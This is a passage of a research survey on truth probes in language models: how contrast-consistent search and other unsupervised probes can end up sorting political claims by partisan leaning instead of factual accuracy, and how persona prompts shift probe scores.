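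This is weaker support than it seems, because this kind of annotation records whether an article presents an event as having happened. If a newspaper correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation counts as a false event. The result shows that some articles report more events as not having happened than others do, which doesn't establish that unreliable claims tend to appear together.

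The tests on Llama-3-8B are more direct. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks. It gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after true ones. The researchers then added a difference-of-means truth direction, scaled to three times its length, to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences. So the model adjusts to the reliability of the preceding text, and the truth direction contributes to this adjustment.

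They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. Between steps 1,000 and 20,000, the share of facts it could complete rose from 0.6% to 65.5%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding context was true rose from 0.47 to 0.75. By the end of training, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. The two phases overlapped much more than in the toy model, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation created the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. The evidence from real models therefore supports the incentive to track reliability better than it supports the particular mechanism.

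### Personas

An older explanation is based on who writes the text. No source is right about everything, so a general notion of truth has to connect sources that are right about different subjects. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that reliable sources resemble each other, for example in formality and in the facts they agree on, and that a model groups them into a truthful persona. They contrast the CDC, the American public health agency, which says most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy website InfoWars, which claims contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer. They define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, so their theory is about expert consensus.

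Their evidence comes partly from Alpaca, an early chat model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the activations for a question predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. Further training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

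An experiment with artificial arithmetic is more revealing about politics, although the researchers did not design it to be. Each equation began with the name of its source. Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two sources nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. A linear probe could then predict whether the model's next answer would be true, even for operators the probe had not been trained on. This prediction was harder when each source was truthful about a different set of operators.

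Since the choice of true meanings was random, only the researchers' labels distinguish the truthful pair of sources from the untruthful pair. Call the pairs "left" and "right" and the same probe becomes a detector of political camp. The experiment shows that a model will represent which of two consistent groups it is imitating, and nothing in it requires either group to be right. (It concerns the model's own coming answer, though, and not a statement that the model reads.)

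### Truth and likelihood

The correlations and interventions described earlier are evidence against a simpler explanation, that truth directions measure how probable a piece of text is. Marks and Tegmark also give examples of false statements that LLaMA-13B rated as probable. Its top prediction for continuing "China is not a country in" was "Asia", and it assigned a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". A probe that measured probability would get such statements wrong.

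A truth direction can still depend on how familiar a sentence is to the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. Probes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. The AUROCs fell as the alterations made the text less probable, and this also happened with other models and datasets. The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so the decline comes from the model's representations, not from probes failing to transfer. If one camp's usual phrasing is rare in the training text, a probe may be less accurate on that camp's claims for this reason alone.

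What sounds true to a model may also differ from what is true, and pretraining does not steadily remove the difference. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The examples fit both "is true" and "sounds true", as do a probe's training statements about cities. They then tested the model on misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance rose and fell between versions of the model saved during pretraining, which suggests that the model switched between the two rules. Wen and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so their results don't show whether a probe's performance would also rise and fall.

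### The political make-up of training data

If what a model represents as true depends partly on how often a claim appears in its training text, the political balance of that text matters. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, leaving code and mathematics out of the pretraining samples.

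| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

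On average, 2.46% of post-training documents are political, compared with 5.4% of pretraining documents, but the political documents in post-training lean further left. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed a left-leaning imbalance in the three pretraining datasets that record web addresses.

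Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the data with the positions that models express on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3 before post-training. This is limited evidence that a model gets its positions from its own training data. The pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well. The comparison also covers only eight issues, and a correlation cannot show that changing the data would change the model.

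The larger limitation for truth probes is that these figures describe attitudes to policies rather than factual claims. A left-leaning document may contain no disputed factual claim, and an article that mentions voter fraud may be debunking it. It is still unknown how often training text asserts that massive voter fraud occurred in 2020.

### When two camps supply rival answers

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy data, false attributes are random, so no particular wrong answer is common. In politics, the same wrong answers recur, and people who give one tend to give the others. What follows is an inference from the toy model, not a reported result.

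Suppose that left-wing writers give each contested subject one attribute, right-wing writers give it another, and each passage comes from a single camp. If a share π of the passages comes from the left, a model that ignores the camp does best by giving the left's answer a probability of π. A model that identifies the camp from the first claim can predict the second with certainty. This reduces its average loss on the second claim by H2(π) bits, the same formula as before with camp in place of truth. The reduction doesn't depend on which camp is right.

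For illustration, the ratio of 1.77 in Dolma 3 would make π about 0.64 and the saving 0.94 bits per contested attribute, more than ten times the saving from tracking random errors in 1% of sequences. But about 95% of pretraining documents have no clear political leaning, so contested attributes are rare and the total saving over a whole dataset could easily be smaller.

There is some evidence that models treat consistent falsehoods differently from random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then took the total probability a model gave to the correct solution and all possible errors, and measured the correct solution's share. A share of 50% would mean that the model only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. In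 a model with 86 million parameters, the share was 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they followed one wrong rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent wrong rule. When the wrong rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 90% of comparisons. The correct answer did have a slight advantage over one consistent error of a different design, and Krestnikov leaves open what happens with competing belief systems in the real world. These results also measure output probabilities rather than a truth direction.

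A model could track an author's political camp along a direction other than the truth direction. After a random error, the model predicts best by spreading probability over many answers, whereas after a claim from the rival camp it predicts best by switching to that camp's answers. Representing reliability and camp separately would therefore help prediction. A probe trained on sentences about cities might then ignore camp, because a sentence about Paris is almost no evidence of its author's politics.

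A truth probe could come to track partisan agreement in two ways. First, if the model has mainly learned the more common answer, the rival answer conflicts with what it learned just as a random error does, and the probe will score the minority's claims as false whether or not they are. Second, one camp's writers may make more mistakes about uncontested matters. The model could then use a single signal for both camp and accuracy, and a claim's score would depend on the general reliability of the people who usually make it. That score would often be right, but it would be too low for an unreliable camp's true claims.

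An extension of the four-token experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Most subjects would be uncontested, with occasional random errors. Two consistent camps would disagree about the rest, and each would be right on half of them. The data would also need neutral sequences that imply the correct attribute, so that correctness is not defined by how often a claim appears. For example, if the attribute is a city's country, these sequences could give the city's distance from other places, and the model could learn from uncontested cities how distances determine the country. The researcher would train a probe only on uncontested subjects, then use it to score true and false contested claims from each camp.

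The probe tracks evidence if its scores favor the attribute that the neutral sequences imply, even when the camp asserting it is in the minority, and it tracks frequency if the scores reverse when the researcher swaps the sizes of the camps. Another version would have one camp make errors on uncontested subjects and test whether its correct contested claims then receive lower scores. For a more realistic test, researchers could further train a full-sized model on invented facts.

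## Unsupervised probes that find political leaning instead of accuracy

Researchers must decide which disputed claims are true before they can train a labelled truth probe on them. Unsupervised methods avoid this step by looking for a direction along which activations behave the way truth values should. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). If CCS worked on political claims, researchers could find out what a model represents as true without first taking a side.

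### How contrast-consistent search works

To make a contrast pair, the researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activation at the last token of each version. Only one answer is correct, but the method doesn't need a label showing which.

The activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. This normalisation works best if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. If "Yes" were always right, every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false, so subtracting the averages would also remove the difference between true and false texts.

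A linear probe then scores both texts. Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the score of the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average, over all pairs, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is small when at least one score is near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which rate both answers as likely to be true, give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent, so their loss of 0.25 comes entirely from the confidence term. The final score for a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

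The loss can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" for the question about cats has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with known answers, keeping whichever orientation is right more than half the time. This takes very little information and is harmless for questions about cats. But if the direction separates political claims by side, the choice of orientation determines which side's claims the probe labels true.

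A simpler method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Here the data are the differences between the two activations in each pair. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, points out that this also favours consistent answers. For a direction w and normalised activations h⁺ and h⁻, the method maximises

Var(w · h⁺) + Var(w · h⁻) − 2 Cov(w · h⁺, w · h⁻).

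Large variances mean the scores are spread out, and a negative covariance means the two halves of a pair tend to get opposite scores. PCA therefore selects for roughly the same properties as the CCS loss, and it has the same sign ambiguity.

### Why a low loss does not single out truth

On ten standard datasets, Burns and colleagues found that CCS did better than asking the model directly. They justify the method by arguing that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent across a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a result about the CCS loss itself that is similar to Levinstein and Herrmann's logical objection to this argument, discussed above.

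Let g be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and suppose that a probe gives p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The consistency term is

[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = (g − g)² = 0.

The confidence term, min(g, 1 − g)², is also 0 because g is always 0 or 1. The final score is (g + g)/2 = g, so the probe reproduces the rule exactly, with the lowest possible loss. The rule could be "a Democrat made this claim" or "this claim has an even number of letters".

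Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Start with any probe and any classification you would like it to produce. Wherever the two disagree, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives the desired classification, and its loss is unchanged. (This needs a corrected confidence term that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, which Farquhar and colleagues also used in their experiments.)

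The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If an activation encodes only that a claim is left-wing, that information is the same whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". A linear probe that used it would give both versions similar scores, which the consistency term penalises. To get a low loss, a linear probe needs a feature that reverses with the answer. Partisan agreement is a better candidate than the number of letters, which is unlikely to reverse this way, because a liberal would tend to answer "Yes" to a left-wing claim and "No" to a right-wing one.

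The earlier model, with a direction E for evidence and L for acceptance by liberals, shows what happens next. With t and s again marking truth and liberal acceptance as +1 or −1, the normalised activations on a balanced set are roughly

h⁺ = t·E + s·L and h⁻ = −t·E − s·L,

so the difference within a pair is 2(t·E + s·L). If E and L are at right angles and t and s are uncorrelated, the differences have a variance of 4|E|² along E and 4|L|² along L. PCA picks the longer direction. If L is twice as long as E, leaning accounts for four times as much variance as truth, and the probe will sort claims by side. Balancing the four cells of true and false claims from each side makes this failure visible in the results, but does not prevent it. A probe trained on correct labels, on the other hand, can use E even when it is short.

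A direction that tracks accuracy or one that tracks political leaning can bring the CCS loss close to zero, so which one the probe finds depends on details of training. In practice, it often finds the more salient feature.

### Probes that found a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by using unsupervised probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, based on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The probes did well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means clustering now separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

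A more realistic version introduced Alice, described as an expert with whom everyone agrees. The prompt gave a review, stated that Alice thought it was positive or negative (again at random), asked "What do you think?", and ended with an answer. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Logistic regression trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the model did represent it. T5-11B, an older Google model, gave a similar result. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce the same effect.

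The experiment closest to politics used a character named Alice, an anti-capitalist who sorted texts by topic but refused to answer "company" even when it was correct. The prompt explained this with examples, then presented a new text without her opinion. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. The result is weaker than it looks because the text to be scored ended with "Alice says" and a choice, so a probe that predicts what Alice would say is arguably right about that text.

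Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the experiment with Alice's explicit opinion. The probe may detect only whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, and not her opinion itself. They still expect better methods to find features other than the model's knowledge. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet, and that each such set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge is. If there were only a few such features, researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few.

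### Asking for correctness and getting leaning

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the test on real political statements. They used Llama 3.1 8B without post-training, so whatever they found came from pretraining. The statements come from LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact ratings described earlier, and each is labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't do well on one by following the other.

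The paper credits the stance labels to Wang but doesn't explain how they were assigned. LIAR has no field for stance, so the labels probably come from the speaker's party, which is only a rough guide to which side accepts a claim.

Each prompt contained a statement, then a claim about it, then the words "I think this claim is", to be completed with "True" or "False". In one version the claim was "The given political statement is factually correct". In the other, it was that the statement was politically left-wing. Canavan and colleagues compared these methods, along with random baselines:

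| Method | How it arrives at a score | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The model's preference for "True" over "False" | none |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The same, after examples that the model labelled itself in earlier rounds | none |
| CCS probe | Direction with a low CCS loss | none |
| PCA probe | Direction of greatest variation within pairs | none |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Direction that separates true from false on an easy task | "larger than" statements |
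| CCS plus easy-to-hard | Weighted sum of the two losses | "larger than" statements |
| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA components | none, or "larger than" statements |
| Supervised ceilings | A probe or a few-shot prompt | correct answers for the task itself |

When the prompt was about leaning, every method's predictions agreed more with the stance labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. When it was about correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the stance labels. The problem is not specific to CCS, since it also occurred with the zero-shot prompt, which involves no probe or training. Matching words might explain the result with Alice, but they cannot explain this one, because nobody in the prompt gives an opinion on the statement.

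The easy-to-hard probe also failed, although all its labels were correct. It represents supervised truth probes poorly, because a probe trained on number comparisons can learn that the bigger number comes first. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but only in preliminary tests on mathematics problems, where this made little difference.

The experiment shows that the probes' scores sorted statements by political side, but not that the probes favoured liberals. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC, so a probe would rate equally well as a detector of leaning whether it scored Democrats' statements as true or as false.

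It is also unclear how much information Llama 3.1 8B has about the statements. Many claims in LIAR concern voting records or state budgets, and a model of this size may not have learned the relevant facts. E in the earlier model would then be close to zero, and every method would find something else. The supervised ceilings can help to settle this. If a probe trained on the correct answers also does badly, Llama probably lacks the facts, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. If it does well, the facts were available and the other methods failed to use them. Canavan and colleagues do not discuss how the ceilings compared with the other methods on LIAR. They also took activations from the layer where CCS performed best on mathematics problems, which may not be the best layer for political facts.

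Their experiments with mathematics are clearer on this point, because most methods could solve the unmodified task. The model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, along with a claim that the first was better. The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They lost less than 5 points when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and less than 2 when they changed its tense. So a method can pick up a salient opinion instead of correctness even when the model has the information to judge correctness, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the kind of feature that competes with truth.

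### Mathematics mixed with political opinions

A good method should also give middling scores to claims with no correct answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with normative claims typical of liberals or conservatives. They had a language model rewrite each political claim as an answer to a question, such as "How should the right to bear arms be treated under the law?", and keep only content that nobody could objectively mark right or wrong. This time they used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Correct solutions should score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between.

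They measured success partly by the AUROC on mathematics and partly by relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ is the average of each, relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ(G) − μ(P))²].

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when the two sets have equal weight, so the ratio is the share of that variance that comes from differences within mathematics. If half the solutions score 1, half score 0, and every political claim scores 0.5, then Var(G) is 0.25, the other terms are zero, and relative confidence is 100%. If the two sets have the same distribution, relative confidence is 50%. If a probe only separates mathematics from politics, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each set, relative confidence is about 3%.

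Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If a method's average score was the same on both sets, the standard deviation of its scores for political opinions was at least 82% of that for mathematics, so it scored political opinions nearly as confidently as mathematics.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by which dataset they came from. An ensemble of PCA components weighted by the easy task was less accurate on mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics but was overconfident about politics, and the researchers' blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that it ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. This may be because the model sees its own earlier labels as examples in each round.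 A small initial lean in the model could lead it to mark liberal answers "True" slightly more often at first. "Liberal answers are true" would then be a simple rule that predicts the labels, and the next round would follow it more closely.

The supervised probe, trained to give normative claims a score of 0.5, performed well. This shows that the activations contain enough information for the task, but not that the model represents normative claims as undecidable. The probe could have learned to output 0.5 whenever the subject was politics. Canavan and colleagues similarly describe the mixture as unrealistic, because the two kinds of example are so different that some methods could tell them apart by subject.

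### Attempted repairs

One repair, proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), is to group the activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters happened to match the political sides, this would remove leaning. Among left-coded claims, half of them true, the "Yes" texts have an average of L, and subtracting it leaves only t·E. Among right-coded claims the average is −L, and subtracting it also leaves only t·E.

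Normalising within each side distorts the probe's scores if one side is more accurate, because it treats both sides as equally accurate on average. Suppose that 80% of the left-coded claims and 20% of the right-coded claims are true. The averages are then L + 0.6E and −L − 0.6E. Subtracting them puts true claims at 0.4 along E if they are left-coded and at 1.6 if they are right-coded, and false claims at −1.6 and −0.4 respectively. The probe still separates true from false in this idealised case, but it scores true right-coded claims much higher than true left-coded ones.

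Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the mathematics problems that included a professor's opinion, and it did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA. They did not run it on LIAR, so its effect on political statements is unknown.

They were more hopeful about ensembles, reasoning that truth might be among the next few most salient features even if it isn't the first. In one version, each probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples and −1 if it doesn't. In the other, the weights depend on how well each probe separates true from false "larger than" statements, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. The second version could help avoid probes that track political leaning, because such probes shouldn't be useful for comparing numbers.

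On LIAR, ensembles of PCA components did agree more with correctness than with political leaning, but this alone does not show that they were accurate. They failed on a parallel task with comments from news sites, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit and the competing feature was toxicity. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided the competing feature there, and it had failed on LIAR. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that no single one dominated made the results worse on the problems with a professor's opinion. Adding labelled number comparisons to the CCS loss did not reliably solve the problem either.

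Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, or consistency conditions more complex than those of CCS and bootstrapping. They warn more broadly that people would use an unsupervised method where they have no trustworthy labels, and so would have no direct way to notice if it had sorted claims by political side.

### What "true" means for statements about values

Other researchers have deliberately applied these methods to value-laden statements. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) trained CCS probes on pairs of "safe" and "harmful" sentences. In one pair, the safe sentence is "Feminists advocate equality" and the harmful one is "Feminists are not interested in equality, they hate men". The researchers added "Yes" to one copy of each sentence and "No" to another, and interpreted the probe's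 scores as the model's internal estimate of how true the sentence is.

A probe could separate these sentences by truth, but also by politeness, by whether liberals would agree, or by whether an AI developer would approve. The paper's two new measures, polar consistency and the contradiction index, do not distinguish between these possibilities. The contradiction index is

p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no),

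which is high when the scores accept both sentences or reject both. In the paper's example of a model that accepts the safe sentence, the four scores are 0.92, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.89 in the order of the formula, and the index is 0.17. In its example of a model that accepts the harmful one, they are 0.14, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.09, and the index is 0.20. Polar consistency, which is close to zero when agreeing with one sentence matches rejecting the other, is 0.001 and 0.003. Two models with opposite views of feminism would look almost the same on both measures. They test whether a probe treats the sentences as opposites, and any consistent partisan would pass. (The paper also reports how accurately the scores separate safe from harmful, which does depend on direction.)

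Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for switching between kinds of sentence pair. So the probes respond to negation, not just to an extra word. But negation also reverses whether a sentence is polite or acceptable to liberals. Models trained to follow instructions separated safe from harmful sentences more accurately. This training may have clarified what the model represents as true, or taught it which sentences people approve of.

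*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses internal coherence maximisation instead of probes. This method labels statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as "true" or "false". It searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that contain no contradictions. It starts with a few random labels, then proposes new ones or changes old ones, and mostly keeps changes that improve the overall score on these two criteria.

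The reference answers for such statements are the judgements of paid online workers. The method's labels matched these answers at least 81% of the time for all four models on a sample of 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a large collection of these judgements. On everyday moral questions from another benchmark, ETHICS, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86%. On questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%.

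"True" here means that most annotators agreed. This is a reasonable target for teaching a model ordinary manners, and Norm Bank is presented as a record of people's views, not as a standard. But majority agreement is not a suitable target for contested questions. ETHICS used annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded items on which they disagreed, which would exclude much of politics. Without such consensus, a search for coherent labels can settle on one camp's answers, as bootstrapped prompting did with the liberal ones. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping as a substitute for internal coherence maximisation because it needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

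Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm human rights for everyone. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, including Democrats and Republicans, to make 8,094 sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". Labels from internal coherence maximisation failed to affirm a right in 4.1% of cases, against 12.0% for pretrained models and 9.9% for chat models. Alizadeh and colleagues call these failures social bias. All models failed less often when the sentence used "should have the right", which suggests that some of the failures were descriptions of the world as it is.

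For some sentences, the benchmark's expected answer is inaccurate. One template states that a group is "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", and the benchmark reverses the scoring, so the expected answer is "false". The list of groups includes people from North Korea, where the government does detain people arbitrarily. A method that elicited the factual information encoded in the model would be marked wrong on that sentence.

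## Probes trained on plain facts and applied to disputed claims

The easy-to-hard probe that Canavan and colleagues tried on political statements was trained only on number comparisons. In November 2026, Kozlowski and colleagues ran a fairer test by training probes on thousands of varied facts and using them to score political claims. They then rescored the same claims while instructing the model to answer as a liberal or as a conservative.

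### The statements and the three probes

The training statements come from the pairs of uncontroversial Wikipedia claims described earlier. For each of 1,149 articles, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote four widely known true claims, then made a false version of each by changing as little as possible. This produced 9,192 statements about places, science, the arts and people's lives. The researchers set aside every statement from 230 of the articles for testing, so a probe could not do well just because it had seen the same article in training.

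Most of the work used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained every probe with the system prompt, where a developer normally puts standing instructions, left empty. Their linear probe is a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers in an activation. A second probe is a logistic regression on eight features they chose from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

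The third probe is built from single words. To get a vector for a word such as "accurate", the researchers put it into five prompts, one of which asks the model what the word means to it, and averaged the activations at the end of each prompt. They did the same for words such as "true" and "factual", and for opposites such as "false" and "mistaken". Training set only the weight of each word. This protects against a probe that relies on accidental wording in the training sentences. It offers less protection against one that measures partisan agreement, since people also call a claim "correct" when they merely agree with it.

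The disputed set has 360 claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. The claims come in opposing pairs, and GPT-5-mini predicted which claim in each pair liberals would endorse and which conservatives would. Kozlowski and colleagues treat these predictions as hypotheses, and they did not label the claims true or false. Llama processed each claim with no system prompt, then with "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and then with the equivalent prompt for a conservative Republican.

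They built a parallel experiment on morality from 8,000 first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor the truth about being sick or lying about it. The 300 disputed actions cover 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions.

### What the probes read

With no persona, the three truth probes classified 94% to 99% of the held-out plain statements correctly. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder probe fell from 97% to 88% when Llama answered as a conservative.

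The results for disputed claims were very different. With no persona, the median probability of "true" for claims that liberals should endorse was 86% from the linear probe and 68% from the sparse-autoencoder probe. The liberal persona raised these medians to 98% and 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes, though the claims and the probe weights were the same.

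Conservative claims moved in the opposite direction. All three probes gave them substantially higher probabilities under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many still scored as false even when Llama was answering as a conservative.

The reversal was clearer on moral questions. The morality probes classified about 99% of the uncontroversial actions correctly. With no persona, they classified nearly all the liberal actions as acceptable, so the liberal persona had little room to raise the scores, while the conservative persona lowered them. For the conservative actions, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

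Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test with linear and word-based probes on seven more models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. All but one of the significant differences between the two personas' scores were in the expected direction. The linear truth probe on Gemma 3 4B instead scored conservative claims higher under the liberal persona. Across the eight models, the gap between personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared roughly 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

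The significance test is hard to pass. It swaps the two personas' scores for whole topics at a time, and 12 topics allow 4,096 combinations of swaps. Even if every topic shifted the same way, the p-value would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, before correcting for 140 comparisons. A non-significant result for one model is therefore weak evidence that the persona had no effect on it.

The researchers also asked Llama "Is it true that...?" ten times about each claim, and had another model rate each answer as affirming, ambivalent or denying. In a second format, Llama had to answer yes or no. With no persona, it tended to affirm the liberal claims and reject the conservative ones. When given a conservative persona, it still rarely denied climate change. The probe readings matched the answers in both respects, which makes the readings believable but also means they added little to what could be learned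 from the answers alone.

### How a fixed probe gives the same claim two scores

A linear probe's weights w stay fixed after training, so a system prompt can change the score only by changing the activation h. Measured in log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], the change in the score of a claim is

w · (h with persona − h without persona).

In log-odds, the liberal persona raised the linear probe's median by about 2.1, from 1.8 (a probability of 86%) to 3.9 (98%). The conservative persona lowered it by more than 1.8, to below zero (under 50%). The sparse-autoencoder probe shifted by 0.3 towards "true" under the liberal persona and by more than 0.75 towards "false" under the conservative one.

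Changing the persona from liberal to conservative lowered one set of claims and raised the other. Adding the same vector to every activation would have raised or lowered all the claims together, so the persona's effect must depend on the content of the claim. Hardly any plain facts crossed the boundary between true and false, so the truth direction still worked under both personas, but the political claims changed position relative to it.

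Kozlowski and colleagues explain this as a reorganisation of how concepts relate to one another. To measure it, they built directions such as good–bad by averaging the difference in activations between the two words in each of ten pairs of opposites. They did this separately for each persona and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative one and close to zero with no system prompt.

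The positions of 9,493 common words show the same change. Words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75), and words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" under the conservative persona (0.79). The correlation was 0.02 with no system prompt and 0.21 when the prompt asked for a helpful AI assistant.

Two further results suggest that the reorganisation is real and affects behaviour. First, the researchers trained separate word vectors on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens per side. The differences between these two sets of vectors correlated at 0.67 with the differences between Llama's two personas, across 528 pairs of directions. Second, they pushed Llama's activations along one direction, such as towards "soft", and measured how its ratings of words changed on another, such as good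 versus bad. The active persona's geometry predicted these side effects better than the opposite persona's did, with correlations of 0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one.

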